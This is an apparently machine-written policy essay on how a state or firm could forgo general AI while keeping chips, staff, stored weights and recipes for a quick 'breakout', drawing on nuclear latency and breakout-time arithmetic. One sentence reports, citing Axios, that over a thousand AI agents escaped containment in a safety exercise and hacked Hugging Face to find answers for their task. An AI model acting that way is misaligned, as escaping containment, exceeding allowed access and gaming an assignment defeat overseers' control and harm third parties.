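# Keeping the Capacity to Build General AI While Forgoing It

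## What it means to forgo general AI and keep the means to build it

A state or company that doubts the safety of general AI can adopt narrow-only restraint, which means building and using narrow AI but not developing general AI. It can do this alone or by agreement with others. Narrow AI is a system built for one domain or a bounded set of tasks, however capable it is there. General AI is a system that can do most cognitive work across domains at or above the level of human experts. If a rival that does not share the doubt builds general AI anyway, the restrained actor may fall behind in science, industry and weapons with little hope of catching up. One possible answer is to hold back but keep the chips, staff, models and know-how for a quick start, much as some states keep the means to build a nuclear bomb without building one.

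Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example that helps explain why an actor might want to keep its choice open. Countries A and B could each build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. If A builds it and B does not, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise A shapes the world order. If B builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise B shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the value of the resulting order is between that of the other two.

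Suppose extinction is worth 0 to A, an order shaped by A is worth 1, and a shared order is worth the midpoint between A's order and B's. If B holds back, A gets 0.5 from rushing and 0.9 times the value of the shared order from holding back too. Holding back is then better for A as long as A values B's order above roughly 0.11, so A need not think well of B. If B rushes, however, A does better by rushing too. Game theorists call this situation, in which each side wants to do what the other does, a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would rush whatever B did. Carlsmith adds that real players may have false beliefs, and that a rival who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush regardless. An actor that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces has a reason to want restraint it can reverse.

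### The blurred line between narrow and general

AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence far faster than any laboratory can determine it. It is narrow by the definition above, because it cannot draft a letter or plan a budget. But it uses attention, a technique at the core of large language models, and it trains on similar chips. A team that builds such systems therefore practices many of the skills needed to build general AI.

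The opposite case is a general language model that its owner restricts to one task, such as answering questions about tax forms. The restriction usually consists of instructions to the model and filters on its inputs and outputs. The model's other abilities remain in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The system would therefore count as narrow if judged by its use, but not if judged by its capability. Capability seems the better test for restraint, since the owner still has a general model and can very quickly decide to use it as one.

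### What the nuclear case supplies

The vocabulary for this position comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In *Influence Without Arms*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) divides building a bomb into three steps: obtaining fissile material, turning it into a weapon, and mounting the weapon on a delivery system such as a missile. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and Fuhrmann notes wide agreement that obtaining it is by far the hardest step. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it from almost identical atoms takes large plants full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel.

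Nuclear electricity programmes use some of the same plants as weapons programmes. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, and the centrifuges that make this fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade. The plutonium that reprocessing plants recover for new reactor fuel can also be used in a bomb. A country can therefore get most of the way to a weapon through a civilian energy programme.

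A state has nuclear latency if it has the means to build a bomb soon but hasn't built one. A threshold state has a high degree of latency and could build one quickly; Japan is the usual example. Neither term implies that the state wants the bomb, but hedging does imply a purpose. Ariel Levite, a scholar of proliferation, gave hedging a standard definition in 2002 as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years using the state's own technical capacity. Breakout is the move from restraint to building, whether openly or in secret. Breakout time is the time from the decision to build until the capability exists. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a narrower version as a benchmark.

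Accidental and deliberate latency can look much the same from outside because both can involve the same nuclear plants. Analysts look for signs that civilian use does not explain, such as more enriched uranium than the country's reactors could burn, military involvement in a supposedly civilian programme, or work on parts that only a bomb needs. In AI, civilian use explains a great deal. A firm that serves a language model to millions of customers needs large data centres just to do that, and a firm that designs drugs with narrow models employs people who could train other kinds. Accidental latency is probably normal for large AI developers. It becomes hedging when a developer keeps chips, people or stored weights that its narrow work does not need.

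The analogy is weakest at the starting point. Most threshold states have never had a bomb, whereas an actor that adopted narrow-only restraint in late 2026 would already have very capable general models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that on clearly defined tasks Anthropic's models were getting better roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. These systems can also act at scale in ways their makers did not intend. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their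 assignment. Whether or not such models meet the full definition of general AI, they are much closer to it than a power reactor is to a warhead. The better nuclear parallel may be South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them.

### Three situations

Who restrains whom makes a large difference to what a hedge has to do.

Under *unilateral restraint*, one actor holds back while its rivals keep building. Carlsmith separates two forms of it. An actor that is "burning a lead" slows down to work on safety, but only as far as it can without falling behind. An actor that drops out of the race stops even though it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe. Keeping the means to build is an attempt at a middle option, in which the actor stops but can rejoin the race later. Catching up takes longer as rivals advance, although diffusion, the spread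 of methods and models from the leading developer to others, may shorten the time needed.

*Mutual restraint* is an arrangement in which two rivals agree to hold each other back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of one such agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. Each party would want to keep some capacity as insurance against cheating, and would have to worry about the capacity the other kept. As an unusual remedy, Carlsmith mentions that the parties could cooperate in building data centres that are vulnerable to attack,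 in case cooperation breaks down.

The remaining situation is *restraint by a firm* whose government may later call on it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that comes close to general AI first. Such a promise binds the firm at most. The chips and staff remain on the territory of a state that could hire them, order their use or seize them in an emergency. So the firm holds the means while the state decides on a breakout, and they may disagree about whether the moment has come. A foreign rival would probably count the firm's capacity as the country's own, whatever the firm had said about its intentions.

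### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Legislators in both the United States and the United Kingdom have begun to propose bills to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but it is still worth examining because it shows in fair detail how one country might forgo general AI while others continue to develop it.

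The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A system counts if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, or if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second definition comes close to general AI as defined above. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, came closer. It covered any system that matches human performance across a broad range of domains or "can easily be modified" to do so. That wording would cover the general model behind a tax-form filter.

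The ban would come with a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Because the threshold measures computing effort rather than generality, the pause would cover a very large narrow model for weather or biology but might not cover a small general one.

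A hedge depends on what the Act would leave in place. The sponsors' summary sets no limit on chips or data centres inside the United States, or on employing researchers. It does call for export controls, but to stop superintelligence elsewhere. American firms could apparently keep their researchers and hardware, and continue buying more hardware. If they did, they would build up an overhang, which is unused capacity that allows a sudden jump when restraint ends.

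The bill would restrict finished models more severely. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, quotes text that forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Reason notes that the bill's own sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is right, the leading laboratories would be in breach for holding models they already have. This is an opponent's reading, and the sponsors' summary suggests a milder outcome for some models, since it has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and reserves destruction for superintelligence. The ban on possession matters a great deal because a country that has deleted its strongest weights must train again instead of restarting from stored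 copies.

The bill also isn't designed as a hedge, because its restrictions don't depend on a foreign rival's progress. The pause would end when a domestic department was ready, and the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Congress would therefore seem to have to amend or repeal the law before the United States could attempt a breakout. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements, so its sponsors appear to regard unilateral restraint as a step towards mutual restraint.

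### What the hedge has to achieve

Latent deterrence means discouraging a rival from an action with the prospect of building the forgone capability in response. Fuhrmann identifies three problems for states that try this with nuclear technology, and these imply conditions that an AI hedge would have to meet.

The capability must be usable in time. A latent power cannot punish at once, and a challenger who sees the delay may expect to escape punishment. Fuhrmann therefore argues that only states with a working enrichment or reprocessing plant have much hope of deterring anyone. In AI, the breakout time has to fit within the response window, the period in which a state can still respond to a rival's breakout before the rival benefits from it. That window is hard to estimate. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR's figures suggest, a rival that breaks out first may extend its lead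 faster than past rates of progress would imply.

Rivals must also believe that the actor would go through with it. Building a bomb harms a state politically and economically, so Fuhrmann expects the threat to convince only where the stakes are high. An AI hedger is also harder to believe because it has said that the general AI it threatens to build may endanger everyone, itself included. The threat still makes sense with Carlsmith's figures, because once B is rushing, A lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% by getting there first. But he also describes a variant in which a second rush adds to the danger. If it adds enough, A should hold back whatever B does. B can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe A's threat.

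Finally, the hedge must *not be so alarming* that it provokes what it guards against. A rival that sees latency as preparation may speed up its own programme, or launch a preventive attack to stop the other side from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Fuhrmann's remedy is for the latent state to persuade others that it is content to remain latent. This is hard to combine with a short breakout time, because the idle chips and stored weights that make a restart faster are also what a nervous rival would expect to find shortly before one. Under mutual restraint, inspectors might calm some of that fear. An actor that restrains itself alone has no inspection agreement and would need another way to show that it intends to remain latent.

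## What has to be kept: chips, people, models and know-how

A quick restart needs more than the idle chips and stored weights that would worry a rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI, and adds that people with the right expertise have to bring them together. An actor that has already built general models also has the models themselves. These ingredients age at very different speeds, and work on narrow AI keeps some of them in use much better than others.

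### Chips and power

Developers generally train and serve models on the same kinds of chip, so a chip used to serve customers this month could be used for training next month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. About half of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to research and development. Anthropic leans further towards research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If either firm gave up general AI but kept its research chips, it would have trouble explaining them as anything other than a reserve.

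However, a narrow business can justify a very large fleet. Meta runs models that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that this work used around half of Meta's working AI chips at the end of 2025, or about 800,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI used about 900,000 for all its research and development. A company that did only this work could therefore own nearly enough chips for a leading developer's research programme.

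Whether those chips could quickly work on one large model depends on how their owner has wired them. In a big training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same model and must exchange results constantly. In serving, many copies of a model run side by side, each on a small group of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on the links between chips as one possible way to enforce a cap on training. Meta trains its recommendation models on thousands of chips, but it used 16,000 for its general language model Llama 3 405B and then built a single cluster of 100,000 for later models. A hedger that wants to be able to convert its narrow clusters probably has to buy faster links than narrow work requires, and an inspector could look for those links.

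Control of the chips can be an obstacle too. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some of these companies also run the developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move this capacity to research. This capacity is roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. A state could draw on more compute than any firm, since Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

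Chips fall behind much faster than they wear out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. On that trend, a leading cluster left unchanged would have 40% of the new leader's performance after one year, 6% after three and 1% after five. If its owner replaced every chip with the newest type but added none, it would still have only about a quarter of the leader's performance after three years. Epoch AI assumes a six-year accounting life for such equipment, so a cluster held in reserve could be almost worthless in a race before its owner had written off its cost. These figures assume that a rival keeps expanding and upgrading. If both sides have stopped, an old cluster does not fall behind,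 and its owner mainly has to keep it in working order.

Chips in a warehouse are a weaker reserve than chips in a running data centre because they still have to be installed. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation, although the cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025. Power is harder to add at short notice. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year. Narrow AI work can at least keep a site and its grid connection in use.

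Rivals can see most of this hardware, because large clusters need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI tracks the growth of Colossus 2, the successor site, partly by satellite. It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that between 33% and 80% of Meta's compute goes to its general AI laboratory, and acknowledges that the figure is rough. Outside analysts are worst at judging how chips are used, so a rival would struggle to tell whether a hedger's chips were doing narrow or general work.

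### People

People who have trained models at the largest scale know things that nobody has written down, such as which irregularities in a training run will pass and which mean the run is failing. This is called tacit knowledge, and people acquire it through practice, often alongside someone who already has it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that a weapon can depend on tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them that the job relied heavily on judgement. The designers' computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, and a newcomer needed years to learn how far to trust them. The paper also compares later bomb programmes with the Manhattan Project, which took about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description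 of the American design from its spies but still took four years from the end of the war. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos but took nearly six years from the decision to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the ability could lapse, and a later state would to some extent have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

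The timings seem weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries also had to build plants for fissile material and had fewer resources. Still, if AI were like this, the option to build it would start to erode as soon as the last general training run ended.

It is less clear than it was a year ago that AI is like this, because general models now do much of the work. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that by May the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a job that would normally take two to three days. One would expect such a repair to depend on experience. In a recurring test, models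 try to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, while Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times.

Judgement has been harder to replace. Anthropic reports that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. METR tested public models on this kind of work for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's June progress report (2026) had described a similar pattern in agents inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects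 that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on problems that called for strategic judgement.

The gap may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when it knew the human choice could be improved on, but the five-month trend is still informative.

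MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore seems to hold for a shrinking part of the job. A hedger that kept a general model to do the engineering would need a small group with good research judgement more than a large engineering staff. But if restraint rules out possessing such models, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might, the hedger would have to rely on human engineers, who may be out of practice. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June article had not written any code for about five months.

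Narrow projects would maintain many skills, but perhaps not those needed to train at larger scale. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that much progress may depend on methods that emerge only when developers train with more compute than before. A team that trained only modest narrow models could not practise these methods. Davidson adds that METR foresees no bottlenecks to further acceleration at Anthropic, which is some evidence against the idea.

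Staff can also leave. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, as part of a wider hiring spree that Epoch AI describes. A hedger under unilateral restraint would have to keep its best people while rivals could offer them large sums and more ambitious work. Departures on this scale tend to become public, so a rival could probably tell if the hedger was losing staff.

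### Stored models

The last general model that an actor trained is its cheapest reserve. Most of the expense is in training. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Storing the model costs almost nothing, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The weights don't decay, so the model loses value only as other people's models improve. Given chips and compatible software, the owner could run it again with its original capabilities and train it further without repeating the original run.

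Weights are the reserve most exposed to theft, for much the same reason. Sastry and colleagues point out that trained models are easy to share and that one party's use takes nothing away from another's. A thief who copies one set of files gets the product of the entire training effort, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice. Chips can't be copied, and a thief who takes a training recipe still has to pay for the training. Theft of the weights would be especially bad for a hedger, because a rival could use the model at once while the hedger was still holding back.

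Offline storage reduces this risk because a shelved model can be kept in a vault, while a model in service has to be on many machines, often in several data centres. But the owner has fewer chances to check that the weights of a shelved model still run on newer chips and software. Outsiders can hardly see a stored model, so a rival would probably assume that a copy exists whatever the hedger said, and deletion would be difficult to prove.

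An actor with no weights of its own could start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Meta did this with Llama 3 405B, which took about twice as many arithmetic operations to train as OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer can't recall published weights, so every hedger has at least the open models to start from. They give it no advantage over a rival, who can download the same files.

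Another way to start is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model picks up many of the same abilities at a fraction of the original cost. This works with a rival's model as long as the rival sells access to it. If the rival broke out in secret, or kept its best model for its own research, the hedger would have no outputs to train on. The hedger could distill its own shelved model instead, but the new model would be about as dated as the old one.

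### Recipes, environments and tests

A training recipe sets out what data to use, in what order and with what settings. It is valuable largely because whoever has it can skip many of the experiments that produced it. Epoch AI compared spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took only a small share of each developer's research compute.

Developers guard this knowledge closely. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs in a public report could help a competitor, a good part of the know-how must be explicit enough to write down, and a hedger can store it as easily as weights.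 But written recipes go out of date, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would make a recipe from late 2026 go out of date sooner than earlier ones did. How much sooner is uncertain, since METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Much recent progress also depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Collections of tasks and their scoring programs are called environments. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. A narrow project in coding or mathematics would therefore build some of the same environments as a developer of general AI. A project on protein structure would build few of them,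 though its staff would still get practice in running a cluster and handling data. A hedger that wanted its narrow work to help maintain its capacity to build general AI would choose coding, but coding also speeds up AI research most directly, so rivals might well see that choice as preparation for building general AI.

Test suites show whether a new model is better than the last one, but they become too easy as models improve. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A hedger that shelved its tests in 2026 might later find them too easy to show which of its new models was better. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, so people would probably have to write many of the replacements.

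| Ingredient | Contribution to a breakout | Does narrow work keep it in use? | Decay | Visibility to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and fast links | Experiments and the training run | Chips yes; fast links only for large narrow models | About 60% of relative performance a year if rivals keep growing | High for quantity, low for use |
| Power and sites | Room to run the chips | Yes | Slow, but rivals' sites grow | High |
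| Engineering skill | Building and repairing the training system | Largely | Models can replace much of it, if the actor keeps them | Moderate, through hiring |
| Research judgement | Choosing what to try and what to trust | In part; less so at the largest scale | Through departures and lack of practice | Low |
| Stored weights | A working general model at once | No, and they need no use | None in themselves; value falls as rivals advance | Very low |
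| Open models and distillation | A fallback starting point | Not applicable | Depends on what others release or sell | High for open models |
| Training recipes | Fewer repeated experiments | Shared methods only | Fast while the field is moving | Very low |
| Environments and tests | Training tasks and measures of progress | In coding and mathematics, mostly | Tests can wear out in one or two years | Low |

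### The cost of holding it

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the whole year, according to Epoch AI. This money comes from general models' revenue and from investors who hope for better models, and a hedger would have to do without most of both.

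An idle reserve could be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid about $1.34 an hour for an H100 equivalent on long rental contracts. At that price, keeping 100,000 of them idle for a year would cost about $1.2 billion, and a reserve as large as OpenAI's research fleet would cost nearly $11 billion. A rich state could treat either sum as a defence expense. A company would have to justify the expense to shareholders every year and keep buying new chips to avoid falling behind.

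A hedger could reduce the cost of keeping its chips by renting them out. SpaceX, which acquired xAI, changed its business model in 2026 to rent out part of its capacity. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Either side can end the Colossus 1 arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. Terms like these would let a hedger recall its chips about three months after deciding to. But SpaceX's tenants include Anthropic and Google, both of which build general models. A hedger that rented to the highest bidder could end up helping others build the general AI it had forgone, unless its tenants were bound by the same restraint.

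It is also hard to leave capacity idle. Managers see a large cost with no output, and researchers see experiments they could be running. They could easily defend small steps, such as building a slightly broader model for a narrow product or doing a trial run to check that the cluster still works as a whole. Some of this use is necessary, because nobody can rely on equipment and skills that have not been used for years. The most convincing test of both would be to train a general model, which the actor has promised not to do.

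## How long a breakout would take

An actor that cannot rehearse a breakout can still try to calculate how long one would take. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme have done this for years, mainly by dividing one quantity by another.

### The uranium calculation

Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the enrichment work needed for one bomb by the work a country's centrifuges can do in a year. They measure both in separative work units (SWU), which account for the amount of uranium and the degree of enrichment. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, puts the work for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU if the country starts with natural uranium. Before the 2015 deal, Iran had about 9,000 working first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, and the latest version of the IR-1 did about 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

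Iran could also start from uranium that it had already enriched to 3.5%. More than half of the enrichment work was then already done, which cut the estimate to about three months. With further enrichment, Iran's stock of this uranium would have yielded about half a dozen bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

American negotiators had instructions to push the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, too little for one bomb. At 1 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 machines need almost exactly a year to do 5,000 SWU. IR-1s had often delivered only 0.75 SWU, which would stretch the time to nearly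 16 months, while the permitted stock would shorten it. Analysts generally concluded that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A larger stock with fewer centrifuges could have given the same breakout time.

The figure covers only the material for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into a metal core, assemble the other parts around it and fit the weapon to a missile. That would take several months or longer and would be easier to hide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations. A country is unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb, and making several takes longer. The calculation also assumes that Iran would use every known plant, although American intelligence thought it more likely to build in secret. Breakout time in this sense is useful for comparing limits, but it is a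 poor forecast of when a country would have a usable weapon.

### The AI counterpart

For AI, the equivalent calculation is a sum:

Breakout time = decision + assembly of chips and staff + training + post-training and testing

Although a breakout strictly begins once the actor has decided, the total should include the time spent deciding, because a hedger responding to a rival loses time while its leaders argue. The decision could be the slowest part, for example if a legislature first had to repeal a ban. Assembly might take days for a reserve already running and months for chips still in a warehouse. Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one, largely through reinforcement learning, and testing shows whether it works and how dangerous it is.

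The training term is a division much like the one for uranium:

Training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose training a general AI takes 10^27 operations and the actor has 200,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as an H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second and finish in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If better methods cut the operations needed threefold a year, the same chips could finish in about 16 days two years later.

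The other terms do not shrink in the same way. If the decision takes one month, assembly two, and post-training and testing another two, the breakout takes about 295 days at first and 166 days two years later. The ninefold reduction in training time shortens the total by less than half. Because training then takes only a tenth of the total, a hedger that wanted to be faster would do better to speed up its decision or its testing.

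Nobody knows how many operations general AI needs. The figure of 10^27 is a round number, about 2.5 times the training compute of Grok 3, which *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates was the most compute-intensive model in mid-2025. The true figure could be lower, and the best models of late 2026 might need only more post-training to become general AI. It could also be far higher, or current methods might fail at any scale. The table gives the training time for four possible requirements on three sets of chips: the 200,000 in the example, a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, and the 27 million that Berg and Ho imagine for a national crash project.

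| Operations needed | 200,000 chips | 1.7 million chips | 27 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 14 days | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 10^27 | 145 days | 17 days | 1 day |
| 10^28 | 4 years | 170 days | 11 days |
| 10^29 | 40 years | 5 years | 107 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, since no developer has made millions of chips work as one machine. The table also leaves out experiments, which take up most of a developer's research compute. A hedger with an outdated recipe would have to repeat some of them, and each might depend on the result of the last. Berg and Ho suggest that such trial runs are part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

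### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in compute needed for a given level of ability, vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold gain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates from threefold to 60-fold. After two years, a gain of sixfold a year would cut the example's 145 days to four, and a gain of 60-fold a year would cut them to about an hour. An hour seems implausible as a forecast, but it shows how much the breakout time depends on this rate.

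Some of the disagreement comes from thin data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then estimated how much ability rises with compute among models that share a recipe, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. They had enough data on shared recipes for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two generations implied gains of four- or fivefold and the third implied 20-fold, a difference the researchers could not explain.

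Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and published results for others added a further factor of less than ten. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind current language models, because its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the claim about large models is an extrapolation. If it is right,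 much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress happened because developers had more compute every year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if progress mostly favours large scale, ability would eventually stagnate on fixed compute, although researchers might then find methods that suit smaller runs. The threefold gain in the example is therefore least certain when nobody is scaling up. When rivals are scaling up, a hedger that freezes its own compute can copy their published methods, but it gets the full benefit only if its own cluster is large too. A small secret project would gain the least. Even slow progress would gradually weaken an agreed cap on training compute, because the same cap would allow more capable models every year.

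### What a crash project could muster

A state could try to move faster by buying or commandeering more chips, but it would also need a site and a power supply to run them. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, while people in the industry would usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project, according to Berg and Ho. A power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes around five years to build. A hedger that starts without a site and power could therefore miss the response window before it trains anything.

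Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated what the United States could do with a crash project. They assumed the government would pool the country's private AI compute and spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. By the end of 2027 the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, drawing 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. It could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, about two years earlier than on the existing trend. Berg and Ho thought power would not be a bottleneck for a while, because the country already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could give the project priority.

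Pooling existing chips would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. This part of the speedup is the most useful to a hedger, because a government could in principle take control of the chips within weeks. The rest of the speedup depends on two and a half years of purchases, which is too slow to answer a sudden breakout. Berg and Ho also warn that the crisis prompting such a project might be a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips.

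More money shortens a breakout only if the remaining work is mostly engineering. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell whether general AI was one Manhattan Project away. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into tasks. By 1942 physicists had done so, and large teams could work on enrichment, metallurgy and explosives in parallel. Levin and Maas call the period in which a crash project could succeed within several years a "runway".

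They propose six signs of a runway:

- researchers have broken the problem into well-defined parts
- they can predict how results improve with more compute and data
- progress depends more on capital than on rare insights
- several approaches can proceed in parallel
- experiments give quick feedback
- laboratories and governments behave as if they know what to do with far more money

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that the runway had not begun, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Anthropic now spends more than that on computing every quarter, which by their test suggests that the runway has begun. Investors can be wrong, though. Levin and Maas mention an American military programme that spent about $100 million a year on general AI from 1983 to 1993, decades too early. They also say there may never be a runway, because one cheap idea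 might remove the last obstacle. In that case a reserve of chips would help whoever had the idea, and nobody could calculate a breakout time beforehand.

### Why the last stretch may be the fastest

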